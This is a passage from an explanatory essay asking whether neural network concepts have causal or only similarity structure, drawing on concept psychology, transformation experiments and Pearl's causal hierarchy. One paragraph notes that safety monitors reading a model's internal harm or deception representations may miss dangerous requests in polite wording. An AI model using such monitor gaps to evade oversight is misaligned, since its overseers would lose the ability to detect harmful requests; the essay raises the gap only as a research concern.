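# Do neural network concepts carry causal theory structure or only similarity structure?

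## What it means for a concept to rest on similarity or on a theory

In psychology, a concept is the mental representation a person uses to sort things into a category, such as dog, flu or lie, and to draw conclusions about its members. Psychologists have long disagreed about what holds a category together in the mind. Some think concepts have similarity structure, meaning that people count a thing as a dog because it shares enough features with known dogs. Others think concepts have theory structure, which depends on beliefs about causes. On this view, people count a thing as a dog because they believe it has whatever makes dogs look and behave as they do. The same question now arises about artificial neural networks, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and come to use words like "dog" and "flu" much as people do.

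A cook who has just chopped a pile of onions has streaming eyes and a runny nose, while her neighbour, who picked up a flu virus yesterday, feels fine so far. The cook looks more like a flu patient, but the neighbour is the one who has flu, because the virus makes the illness what it is and the runny nose is only an effect of the virus. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also uses flu to introduce the causal view, on which people know that flu patients have a virus and a runny nose, and also that the virus causes the runny nose. Sorting by symptoms and sorting by causes usually give the same answer, because viruses usually produce symptoms, so nobody can tell which one a person or a network is using by watching it classify ordinary cases.

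### Prototypes and exemplars

The resemblance views arose from problems with the older view that concepts are definitions. If a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man, then all unmarried men are bachelors to the same degree. But few definitions of everyday concepts have survived scrutiny, and people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence's *Concepts* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) gives the example of fruit. People rate apples as more typical than plums, and they are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit. A definition is consistent with that finding but doesn't explain it.

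On the prototype view, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, a concept is a summary of the properties its members typically have, and a thing belongs if it has enough of them. A penguin doesn't fly, but it has enough of the other typical properties to count as a bird, though an atypical one. On the exemplar view, a person remembers individual birds instead of a summary and compares a new animal with them.

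Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, gave the exemplar view a form exact enough to compute with. Their model compares two items one dimension at a time (colour, shape, size and so on) and gives each dimension a similarity value between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match. It then multiplies the values:

similarity(x, y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each mismatching feature therefore multiplies the total by a number below 1. A second rule, the choice rule, turns similarities into probabilities:

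P(x belongs to A) = (summed similarity of x to the stored members of A) ÷ (summed similarity of x to everything stored)

Medin and Schaffer illustrate the model with items coded as four digits, each standing for one of two values on a dimension, such as red or blue. Suppose a learner has stored 1110 and 1010 as members of category A, and 0001 and 1100 as members of category B, and now meets 1101. Each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5. The new item differs from 1100 in one place (similarity 0.5), from 0001 in two (0.25), from 1110 in two (0.25) and from 1010 in three (0.125). The similarities to B's members add up to 0.75, out of a total of 1.125 for both categories, so the learner chooses B with probability two thirds. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1 instead, the probability rises to about 91 percent, because the nearest stored item now outweighs the other three combined.

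Medin and Schaffer multiply matches instead of adding them so that a single important mismatch can sharply reduce similarity. A mannequin, for example, matches a human being on many dimensions, but nobody mistakes it for one. Suppose it matches on nine dimensions out of ten and differs only in not being alive. An adding rule would make it 90 percent human. Under the multiplying rule, a value of 0.01 for that mismatch reduces overall similarity to 0.01, even if the other nine dimensions match perfectly. Attention can also change how much a dimension counts, so a learner who has learned that being alive is important can weight it heavily.

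With the right feature weights, a similarity model that contains no causal information will classify mannequins correctly, so a single correct answer about a deceptive case cannot show that a theory produced it. Such a model does not represent which feature produces which. It can represent that fever and virus both count towards flu, and how much each counts, without representing that the virus causes the fever.

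This account also has a geometric version, which connects naturally to neural networks. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, items are points in a space, and the similarity between two items falls off exponentially with the distance d between them, as e^(−d). If d is the sum of the differences along each dimension, the multiplying rule follows, because e^(−(d₁ + d₂)) equals e^(−d₁) × e^(−d₂).

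### Theories and causal graphs

The "theory theory" in psychology holds that concepts relate to one another as the terms of a scientific theory do, and that deciding what something is resembles explaining it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which children maintain that an animal altered to look like another species still belongs to its original species. Prototypes explain quick judgments well but explain considered judgments like these poorly.

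The theory view has its own problems. If a concept gets its content from a whole theory, then a doctor and a patient with different beliefs about viruses may not share the concept of flu, and the patient may lose the concept and gain another after reading a leaflet. Margolis and Laurence also report that many supposed cases of children overhauling their theories, as scientists sometimes do, have proved controversial. The dispute in psychology has mostly ended. According to Shea in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers came to accept that prototypes, exemplars and small theories all play a part, and that one person may use different ones for the same subject on different occasions. A neural network could also use both similarity and theory structure, so the useful question is which one determines its answer on a given task, particularly when the two would lead to different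 answers.

A causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, makes the idea of a "theory" more precise. In a graph for flu, arrows run from the virus to fever and to a runny nose, and another runs from chopped onions to the runny nose. The standard example of why such arrows can't simply be read off correlations is the barometer, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and then brings a storm, so the mercury predicts the storm well, though neither causes the other.

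The graph is useful when someone intervenes. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. Hausman (2010) says in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* that conditioning on an observation takes the existing probabilities as given, while intervening changes them.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how far predictions based on correlation can differ from predictions based on causes. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Over 100 days she eats bananas on 18 of the 20 deficient days and 8 of the 80 normal ones, and she gets a migraine on about 17 of those 26 days. Someone who sees her eating a banana should therefore put the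 chance of a migraine at about 0.65. If someone else decides, regardless of her condition, that she will eat a banana today, her eating it is no longer evidence of a deficiency, and the chance of a migraine is the overall rate, 0.26. A system that had learned only which events occur together would answer 0.65 in both cases.

Interventions also affect variables only in the direction of the arrows, from cause to effect. The same encyclopedia entry describes a gas grill with the knob on high, a high flame and well-done meat. If someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. Similarly, the onions give the cook a runny nose but don't affect whether she has a virus.

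Counterfactuals go one step further, since they concern a case whose outcome is already known. To work out what would have happened, one uses the observed facts to update one's beliefs about the background conditions, makes the change in the model, and recomputes what follows. Suppose, in another of the entry's examples, that 11 percent of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer and 6 percent of unexposed people do. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer. The probability that he would have escaped it without the asbestos could be anything from 0.45 to 1, depending on how many people are sensitive to asbestos and how many would have fallen ill anyway, which the two percentages don't determine. Even a learner with perfect statistics and the correct causal graph may therefore be unable to answer some counterfactual questions.

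Most of the tests in later sections require something more modest, counterfactual generalisation, which means answering correctly about altered cases where features that normally go together have been separated. The onion-chopping cook is such a case. How hard it is depends on what the learner has seen before. A model that has read many stories about cooks with runny noses can answer correctly about her by relying on her resemblance to the cooks in those stories.

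### Looking inside a network

A language model works on lists of numbers, called vectors. It first splits text into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding, which may be thousands of numbers long. (Researchers also use "embedding" for a single vector that represents a whole sentence or image.) Training sets these numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Long before language models, linguists proposed the underlying idea, known as the distributional hypothesis, that the words around a word are enough to identify its meaning. Shea connects this hypothesis with language models.

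The model then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from the rest of the text. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for a given input. The word "bank" has the same initial embedding in every sentence, but its activation a few layers later can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

To compare two vectors, researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

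cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, vectors at right angles 0 and opposite vectors −1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so "virus" is as close to "fever" as "fever" is to "virus". Causal arrows run one way, so a table of cosines cannot by itself contain a causal graph, although the network that produced the vectors may hold one in some other form.

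A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To look for information about flu, a researcher would collect texts about people with and without it, record the network's activation h for each text, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the flu cases and negative for the others. If the probe also works on texts it was not fitted to, the activations carry information that separates the two groups. The network may not use that information, so researchers test whether it does with ablation. They remove part of the internal state, perhaps by setting some units to zero or by subtracting the component of h along w, and check whether the model's answers change.

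A neural network is itself a causal system. A probe observes its activations, while an ablation intervenes by removing part of them. The direction a probe finds may therefore predict the model's answer without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm.

### Three things called "a network's concept"

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a concept is an inner representation or an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and reason about them. The difference can often be ignored when discussing people, but not when discussing neural networks, because researchers can inspect a network's internals and they use the phrase "the network's concept of harm" for three different things.

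**The concept in use** is the pattern in the model's answers: what it labels harmful, what it infers from that label, and how its answer changes when someone alters the case. This sense is close to the ability view, and psychologists' tests apply to it most directly.

**The encoded concept** is whatever the activations represent about harm, which may not match the pattern in the answers. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, retold by Margolis and Laurence, we can sensibly describe a chess computer as thinking it's good to get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. A network can also encode a distinction that never affects its output.

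**The probed concept** is what a probe, a classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, detects. It depends partly on the training examples the researcher chose. If every harmful text in the training set mentions weapons and no harmless text does, the probe may detect weapons rather than harm. The network might still encode harm in directions the probe ignores.

Evidence about one of these is therefore only indirect evidence about the others. For example, a model can correctly answer that a disguised animal is still the same kind of animal while a probe on the model's activations classifies the animal by its appearance, and both results would be sound.

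The distinction matters in practice because some AI safety methods supervise a model by reading or changing its internal representations of concepts such as harm or deception. If those representations have only similarity structure, a monitor that reads them may work on cases that resemble its training examples but miss a dangerous request in polite, technical wording, or wrongly flag a crime novel.

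## How psychologists tell the two apart in people

Psychologists separate appearance from cause by telling people stories in which something unusual happens to a familiar thing. In a transformation task, the thing is changed until it looks like another kind of thing, and the listener says what it is now. The model for later tasks came from *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989) by the developmental psychologist Frank Keil, in which doctors alter a raccoon until it resembles a skunk.

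JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, demonstrates the procedure. A child sees a picture of a raccoon and hears that doctors shaved and dyed its fur to make it black and white, gave it a puffy tail and attached containers of foul-smelling liquid. The child then sees a picture of the result and says whether the animal is a raccoon or a skunk. In a matching story about an artifact, the doctors sawed the handle and spout off a coffeepot, cut a window in it and filled it with bird food. An answer scores 1 if the child thinks the thing has changed kind, 2 if unsure, and 3 if the child thinks it is still the same kind of thing.

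Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's average scores from his graphs:

| Children | Mean age | Biological kinds | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

If every child had given a definite answer, these averages would mean that kindergarteners kept an animal or plant in its original kind about 38 percent of the time, second graders 75 percent, and fourth graders 90 percent. Children of every age mostly accepted that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder, so the older children were not simply repeating the first name they had heard.

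Later summaries disagree about when children start to answer "raccoon". Gelman's *Psychological essentialism in children* put it at four or five years, but her more recent review, *Childhood Essentialism*, put it at seven or eight, which fits Keil's own averages much better. The disagreement may come partly from mixing easy and hard pairs. According to the recent review, children of four or five already deny that a porcupine can become a cactus. Pairs of furry animals of similar size are harder to judge.

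Keil also ran discovery studies, in which children hear about an unaltered animal that looks and acts like a horse, and then learn that it has the insides and ancestry of a cow. Younger children tend to call it a horse and older ones a cow, but children come to answer "cow" later and less confidently than they answer "raccoon" in the surgery story. This may be because the child in the surgery story knows from the start that the animal is a raccoon and has only to decide whether doctors can change that. In the discovery story, the child has to work out what kind of animal it is from its insides and parents, even though it looks and acts like a horse.

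Keil's result may depend partly on how his interviewers asked their questions. They knew the hypothesis, challenged the children's answers and often told them what parents or babies the animal had. Asplin tested fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults, using a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypothesis. For familiar animals and plants, their first answers averaged 1.0, 1.35 and 1.6 on Keil's scale. The older groups still treated animals differently from artifacts, but even the adults scored below Keil's kindergarteners. When the interviewer asked what kind of babies the animal would have, the averages rose to 1.48, 1.73 and 2.27. Eight of the 45 participants consistently called the altered animal by its new name but expected it to have babies of the old kind. Asplin thinks Keil's persistent questioning may have made children think harder or may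 have led them to the answer he expected, but her data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Insides and upbringing

The usual explanation for the answer "raccoon" is psychological essentialism, the tendency to believe that members of a kind share a hidden nature that causes their visible features. Gelman describes this hidden nature as a placeholder, because someone can be sure that something makes a tiger a tiger without knowing what it is. Biologists would reject the belief itself, since no inner property is identical in all members of a species. Essentialism is a form of theory structure, although the theory may consist of only one unknown cause and many known effects.

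Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected that Keil's task was too hard to reveal what young children know. A four-year-old may understand that insides matter but not know which of two names suits a raccoon that has had surgery. So they asked 31 four- and five-year-olds a simpler question, whether a dog would still be a dog if someone took out its blood and bones and left only the outside. They also asked whether it would still be a dog if someone took away its fur and, as a control, if it stood up.

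Gelman and Wellman asked children about seven items whose insides matter, including a turtle, an egg and a car. Children said the item was no longer the same thing in 72 percent of cases when it lost its insides, 35 percent when it lost its outside and 12 percent when it only moved. They said it could no longer do what it normally does, such as bark and eat dog food, in 92, 29 and 15 percent of cases, respectively. They said an emptied jar or refrigerator was no longer the same thing in only 17 percent of cases, so they were not applying the same rule about insides to everything. The comparison is a bit uneven because Gelman and Wellman removed only the outermost layer, so a dog without its insides had lost much more than a dog without its outside. A child who judged only by how much was missing might give similar answers.

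Their studies of upbringing avoid that problem. Four-year-olds heard about Edith, a newborn calf that went to live on a pig farm and never saw another cow. They then had to say whether the grown Edith would have a straight or curly tail, and whether she would moo or oink. Across five such animals, the children chose the birth species' physical features 67 percent of the time, and its behaviour even more often.

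Children might answer "moo" because they associate it with "cow", without any belief about what calves carry inside them. To test this, the researchers asked twelve other children which features the animals had as babies. These children attributed the adult physical features to the babies only 40 percent of the time, so children seem to expect these features to develop. But they attributed the adult behaviour to the babies 87 percent of the time, so association could still explain the answers about mooing.

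A final study used seeds, which look nothing like the plants they become. The researchers described a seed that came from an apple and that someone planted in a flower pot, but they never called it an apple seed. Children with an average age of five years and one month answered according to the seed's origin on 6.0 of 7 questions. A group about nine months younger averaged 4.17, close to chance. Seven of the twelve children in that group were right almost every time and the other five were wrong almost every time, so they were not guessing. Gelman and Wellman suggest that the five had not yet learned that seeds are young plants. If so, a child may have the general belief about hidden natures and still fail a test of it because they don't know one fact about the subject.

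### Typical of one kind, a member of another

In 1989, Lance Rips published experiments that seemed to provide direct evidence against the similarity view in adults. *Metamorphosis* (Hampton, Estes and Simmons, 2007) describes one of the stories he used, in which toxic waste makes a birdlike creature look and act like an insect. It later mates with one of its original kind and has birdlike young. Participants rated the changed creature as more similar to an insect and more typical of insects, but more likely to be a bird.

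In a second story, the change is natural. A birdlike "sorp" matures into an insect-like "doon", much as a tadpole becomes a frog, and two doons produce sorps. Participants rated the young creature as more typical of a bird but more likely to be an insect. If people judged membership by similarity alone, the two ratings should not go in opposite directions.

Rips's result depends on what people take similarity to mean. Hampton and colleagues report that Robert Goldstone, in an unpublished experiment, repeated the task with Rips's stories but told people to use all the information they had when judging likeness. The gap between likeness and category membership disappeared. Charles Kalish found that it shrank or disappeared when he asked how typical the animal was "biologically speaking". So Rips's ratings show that people look beyond surface features when they decide what a thing is. A similarity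 theorist can accept that if parents, offspring and chromosomes also count as features.

### Causes and combinations of features

Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues found that people give a feature more weight when it causes other features, which is known as the causal status effect. In *Causal Status as a Determinant of Feature Centrality* (2000), participants read about invented animals such as "roobans", which tend to eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Some also read that eating fruit makes roobans' feet sticky and that sticky feet help them climb to their nests. Those participants judged an animal that didn't eat fruit less likely to be a rooban than one that didn't nest in trees.

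This is evidence that people use causal beliefs to set the weights. As with the mannequin, though, a similarity model could use the same weights without any causal information.

Bob Rehder's causal-model account, which he developed in *A Causal-Model Theory of Conceptual Representation and Categorization* (2003), makes causes matter in a way that weights cannot imitate. On his account, people judge how well an animal belongs to a category by how likely the category's causal graph is to produce that animal's combination of features. Suppose 80 percent of roobans eat fruit. Eating fruit makes a rooban's feet sticky with probability 0.75, and something else makes them sticky with probability 0.2. A fruit-eating rooban then has sticky feet with probability 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

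- eats fruit, sticky feet: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- eats fruit, ordinary feet: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- no fruit, sticky feet: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- no fruit, ordinary feet: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The animal with only sticky feet lacks the cause. It fits worse than the animal that lacks only the effect, which agrees with Ahn's finding, and worse than the animal with neither feature. Comparison with a typical rooban cannot give that last result, because under the multiplying rule a second mismatch can only reduce similarity further. Rehder found that people's ratings depend on whether an animal's features fit together causally, as well as on how many it has. He taught people the causal links in words, not through examples, so they could not have picked up the combinations from remembered animals.

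### What the answer "raccoon" can show

It is worth working out what the two views predict for the raccoon itself. Suppose an animal has black fur, a white stripe, a puffy tail and a strong smell, and a breeder's record says that its parents were raccoons. Take the multiplying rule of Medin and Schaffer, let every mismatch multiply similarity by 0.3, and compare the animal with a typical skunk and a typical raccoon. It differs from the skunk only in ancestry and from the raccoon in four surface features:

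similarity to skunk = 0.3

similarity to raccoon = 0.3⁴ = 0.0081

P(skunk) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.0081) ≈ 0.97

Someone with a causal model instead reasons that a white stripe is normally evidence of being a skunk because being a skunk normally causes one. The surgery is an intervention that produced the stripe and the other altered features, so they are no longer evidence for or against the animal being a skunk. The only evidence left is that its parents are raccoons, so the person concludes that it is a raccoon.

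So far the two views make different predictions. But suppose the similarity model gives ancestry so much weight that a mismatch in ancestry multiplies similarity by 0.001. Similarity to the skunk then falls to 0.001, similarity to the raccoon is still 0.0081, and the model answers "raccoon" with probability 0.0081 ÷ 0.0091, or about 0.89. Anyone who saw only that answer would take the model for an essentialist, even though it has no information about what surgery does.

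A better test keeps the animal's final features the same and varies how it got them. Surgeons produce none, some or all of its stripe, fur, tail and smell, and the rest grow naturally. Suppose the animal is equally likely at first to be a skunk or a raccoon, each natural feature is nine times as likely in a skunk as in a raccoon, and a record of raccoon parents is 1,000 times as likely for a raccoon as for a skunk. With no surgery, the odds are 9⁴ to 1,000, or 6,561 to 1,000, in favour of a skunk, so the breeder has probably mixed up the records. Each feature that surgeons produced divides the odds of a skunk by nine.

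| Features surgeons produced | Causal model: P(raccoon) | Similarity, every mismatch 0.3 | Similarity, ancestry mismatch 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| One | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Two | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Four | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

The similarity columns do not change, because each story ends with the same animal. Adding "has had surgery" as a sixth feature would not change the predicted choices, because ordinary raccoons and ordinary skunks both lack it. The extra mismatch multiplies both similarities by the same number, which cancels out of the choice rule.

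A learner could get around this by matching the new story to remembered ones in which altered animals kept their kind, and a language model may well have read about Keil's raccoon. Getting the whole first column right from memory would be harder, since the remembered stories would have to include animals with one altered feature, two altered features and so on. Varying the cause of the alteration also helps, because a stripe from spilled paint should count as little toward the animal's kind as a stripe from surgery.

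### How essentialist are people?

Hampton and colleagues reran Rips's experiment with tighter controls, and their data can also serve as a version of this test. In every story, a creature that starts as one kind of animal comes to look and act like another, but its offspring resemble the first kind. The stories differ only in the cause of the change, which is an accidental mutation in some and natural maturation in others.

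In the first experiment, 32 Princeton undergraduates rated creatures from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind). After the change, the average typicality rating was 8.5 for mutated creatures and 8.4 for matured ones, while the average membership ratings were 4.8 and 6.5. On these averages people pass the test, because a creature's history affected what they thought it was but barely affected what they thought it resembled.

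The averages, however, combine several different patterns of response. Twelve of the 32 students classified the creature by its current appearance and behaviour, whatever had caused the change. Nine always kept it in its original kind. Five followed the pattern Rips had predicted, keeping a mutated creature in its old kind and assigning both stages of a maturing one to the adult kind. Three others thought that maturation changes a creature's kind and mutation doesn't. Only these last two groups, a quarter of the sample, clearly based their answers on the cause of the change. The remaining three students fitted no single pattern.

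Essentialist answers became rarer still when the researchers changed the questions. In the second experiment they asked each person about either typicality or membership, since people who answer both may feel they should give different answers. Of the 32 students who judged membership, 59 percent went by appearance and behaviour and 25 percent gave an essentialist pattern of answers. The third experiment asked 46 students at the University of Georgia what each creature was before and after its change. The researchers expected this to produce more essentialist answers, because it made people consider whether an animal can change kind at all. Instead, 37 of the 46 went by appearance, and only one answered differently for mutation and maturation. Another 47 students read the stories with no mention of offspring, and all but one went by appearance. Of the 110 people who judged membership from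 stories that mentioned offspring, seven gave the pattern Rips had described.

Hampton and colleagues mostly resist the conclusion that most of these students' concepts had only similarity structure. They distinguish strict essentialism from causal homeostasis, the view that an animal belongs to its kind because of a whole system of internal processes that produce and maintain its features. Toxic waste that makes a bird behave like an insect has presumably altered those processes, so someone who holds this view can call the creature an insect for causal reasons, even though its young are birds.

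The students' written explanations give this some support. Of the twelve in the first experiment who went by appearance, ten mentioned deeper or causal considerations at least some of the time. One reasoned that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck. In the third experiment, people who had read about the offspring were less confident about the changed creature's kind than people who hadn't (4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), so they had apparently considered the offspring as evidence and rejected it. But Hampton and colleagues accept that the choices alone don't rule out that people simply went by appearance, or picked the most useful name for a thing that looks and acts like an insect.

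I find the explanations suggestive rather than decisive, since people can produce a causal reason after making a choice on other grounds.

People's judgments on transformation tasks also vary with the subject matter. In *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), 189 children and adults judged altered foods, natural kinds and artifacts, and they judged foods differently from the other two. To claim that a network falls short of people on such a task, researchers therefore need answers from people who were asked the same questions in the same words.

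### Labels as features

A similar dispute concerns property induction, which means judging whether a new property of one category also holds of another. Gelman and Ellen Markman showed three- and four-year-olds a leaf, a beetle and a leaf-insect, an insect that looks very much like a leaf. When the children heard the leaf called "leaf" and both insects called "bug", they expected the leaf-insect to share new properties with the beetle. *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories* (Gelman, 1988) describes such reliance on category membership in children as young as three and a half.

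Vladimir Sloutsky explains these answers without categories of that sort. On his account, a young child treats a name as one more feature of an object, so sharing a name makes two things more similar. Suppose that the leaf-insect shares the beetle's name but differs from the beetle in three visible features and from the leaf in only one. If each visible mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5 and a mismatch in name multiplies it by 0.1, the leaf-insect's similarity to the leaf is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and its similarity to the beetle is 0.5³ = 0.125. The child then chooses the beetle with probability 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.05) = 0.71. This is the same problem as in the raccoon case, with the name in place of ancestry.

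In *When Looks Are Everything* (2007), Sloutsky, Heidi Kloos and Anna Fisher taught four- and five-year-olds to sort invented creatures by a rule that ignored overall appearance. The children learned the rule, but when they had to guess which creatures shared a new property, they went by appearance anyway.

Gelman replies in her earlier review that four-year-olds do more than match names. They extend a property to other members of a category when it is lasting, but not when it is temporary or accidental. This is better evidence for her side than the leaf-insect, because a fixed set of similarities would produce the same answer for every property. It isn't conclusive, since a child might attend to different features when thinking about different properties. Invented creatures aren't a neutral test, because even an essentialist child might ignore an arbitrary sorting rule, having no reason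 to think it picks out a real kind.

### Purpose as the hidden nature

If people do believe in hidden natures, they may take a thing's nature to be its telos, or what it is for, as *Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2019) proposes. Most people in the paper's pilot study said that the true purpose of bees is to make honey or pollinate flowers, and that the true purpose of spiders is to spin webs or catch insects. Another candidate is what science has found in the thing, such as DNA in tigers or H₂O in water. The paper cites evidence against this from the psychologist Barbara Malt. She found in 1994 that people consider pool water to be water even though they think it contains less H₂O (about 82 percent) than tea (about 91 percent), which they don't consider water.

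In the first experiment, participants read about scientists who operate on a bee until it looks like a spider. The scientists remove its wings and antennae, lengthen its legs and add two more, insert something for making webs, and train it to eat insects. About half of the 229 participants in the analysis read that the animal now only spins webs and eats insects, and the others read that it still only pollinates flowers and makes honey. On a scale from 1 (definitely a bee) to 7 (definitely a spider), the average rating was 5.73 for the web-spinner and 2.57 for the honey-maker.

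A second experiment reversed the arrangement. The scientists replaced the bee's insides with a spider's and left its appearance alone. The animal that spun webs now had an average rating of 5.00, and the one that made honey averaged 1.97. People were willing to call an animal with a spider's insides a bee as long as it made honey, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they locate an animal's hidden nature in its insides.

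Children respond to purpose as well. In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues told 40 children aged four to twelve stories about an animal that was transformed, varying separately whether its appearance and its purpose changed. A change of purpose cut the odds that a child would call the animal the same to about a fifth, and a change of appearance cut them to about a seventh. It was not clear from the data which effect was larger.

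In *Against Teleological Essentialism* (2021), Eleonore Neufeld argues that the older view predicts all of this. If a hidden nature causes bees to make honey, then making honey is evidence that an animal still has that nature, and spinning webs is evidence that it has lost it. People would be using purpose to diagnose the essence, as a doctor uses a fever to diagnose flu, and the essence could still be something like DNA. In *Are We Teleologically Essentialist?* (2022), Sehrang Joo and Sami Yousif also question whether purpose has the special role that Rose and Nichols give it. The stories leave room for doubt because they convey what the animal is for only by describing what it does, so every change in purpose is also a change in behaviour.

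Neufeld's explanation fits the second experiment well. If an animal goes on making honey after losing its insides, people have some reason to think that its bee nature was somewhere else. The first experiment is harder for her to explain. The scientists installed the web-making equipment and trained the animal to eat insects, so its new behaviour can be explained without appealing to its nature. If people reasoned as they do when they judge that the raccoon is still a raccoon, web-spinning should have had little effect on their ratings, yet the ratings moved most of the way towards "spider". Either people did not discount behaviour that the surgery explained, or they took the loss of honey-making as a sign of deeper damage, or what an animal does is part of what they mean by its kind. An experiment could help to separate these possibilities by varying how the animal came to have the same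 final behaviour.

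## The case that networks hold only similarity structure

Many people in those experiments went by appearance, but some clearly used what they knew about causes. Sceptics think a neural network does only the first, because its concepts contain only what it has learned about which words and features tend to occur together. A sceptic can accept that a chatbot calls Keil's altered raccoon a raccoon, because the chatbot may only be repeating what psychologists have written.

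### What correlations leave open

The most general argument for this view is based on how language models learn. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model processes text that people have already written and adjusts its parameters to predict each next word. It never changes anything in the world to see what happens. Sceptics argue that no amount of such data is generally enough to determine what would happen if someone did make a change.

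Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a theorem of this kind. They start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three layers of questions, which are about seeing (what can we infer about a disease from a symptom?), doing (will aspirin cure my headache?) and imagining (was it the aspirin that cured it?). All three can be answered using a structural causal model. It has hidden background variables, a probability for each of their values, and a function for each visible variable that determines its value from its causes. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant.

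Their two-variable example concerns a drug and recovery. Hospital records show that half the patients take the drug and half recover, and that those who take it recover no more often than those who don't. The records fit two different worlds, which we can describe with four equally large groups of patients:

| Group | Takes the drug by choice | Recovers | Would recover if given the drug, world 1 | Would recover if given the drug, world 2 |
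|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No | Yes |

In world 1 the drug does nothing. In world 2 it would cure group D, but nobody in group D ever takes it, so the records look the same. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, half the patients would recover in world 1 and three quarters in world 2. A learner with unlimited records could not tell which to expect.

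The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for any causal model there is a second model that gives the same observed probabilities but predicts a different effect for some intervention. If the visible variables are correlated, the second model can be one in which a single hidden variable causes all of them and none affects any other. For flu, a hidden factor would produce both the virus and the fever, and the virus would have no effect on the fever. Similarly, knowing the effects of every intervention isn't enough to answer every counterfactual question, except in a set of models with probability zero. More data of the same kind or more computing power wouldn't remove either limit.

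*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) examines a family of causal models in which a fixed amount of information can be enough to answer every observational question, however many variables there are, while the amount needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. Ten times as many variables therefore require about a hundred times as much information about interventions. Training that rewards only prediction does not reward storing this extra information. The result concerns worst cases, so it does not establish how much information is needed in ordinary ones.

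Pearl (2018) describes seven tasks that he considers impossible for systems that learn only associations. The theorem is about what data determine, so it doesn't prove that language models are such systems. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it doesn't make causal inference impossible either, because a learner that also makes assumptions about the causal graph can often recover part of the graph from observations. In the drug example, a learner that assumed independence is never a coincidence would choose world 1, and would be wrong if world 2 were the real one.

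The more important reply is that text includes the results of interventions as well as passive observations. In another example from the same chapter, patients who take a certain drug survive 74 percent of the time and other patients 32 percent, but only because doctors mostly give it to people with a symptom that goes with natural resistance to the disease. If everyone had to take the drug, 25 percent would survive, and if nobody took it, 40 percent would. A network trained on the hospital's records would learn the first pair of numbers, while one trained on a published report of a randomised trial would learn the second pair, which is information about an intervention. Repair manuals, recipes and bug reports also describe what happened when somebody changed something.

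A sceptic can answer that the network still only predicts sentences. It may link the words "gave everyone the drug" to "25 percent" just as it links "salt" to "pepper", and be unable to answer questions about an intervention that no one has reported. This is possible, and at least one network, trained on planetary orbits, predicted well without learning the underlying law. But the theorem can't establish this for language models, because text contains some of the information that, according to the theorem, is missing.

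Developers also train deployed models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer or takes an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning in the layer of doing. How much causal evidence it provides depends on what the model acts on. A model that edits a program and then runs the tests gets evidence about what its edits cause. If the model is instead rewarded for answers people like, it gets evidence about their preferences but little about whether viruses cause fevers.

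### Belonging to a kind and merely accompanying it

The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues make a narrower argument. They distinguish principled properties, which a thing has because of the kind of thing it is, from properties that are merely common among things of that kind. Telling time is a principled property of watches, but being yellow is not a principled property of school buses, even though most of them are yellow.

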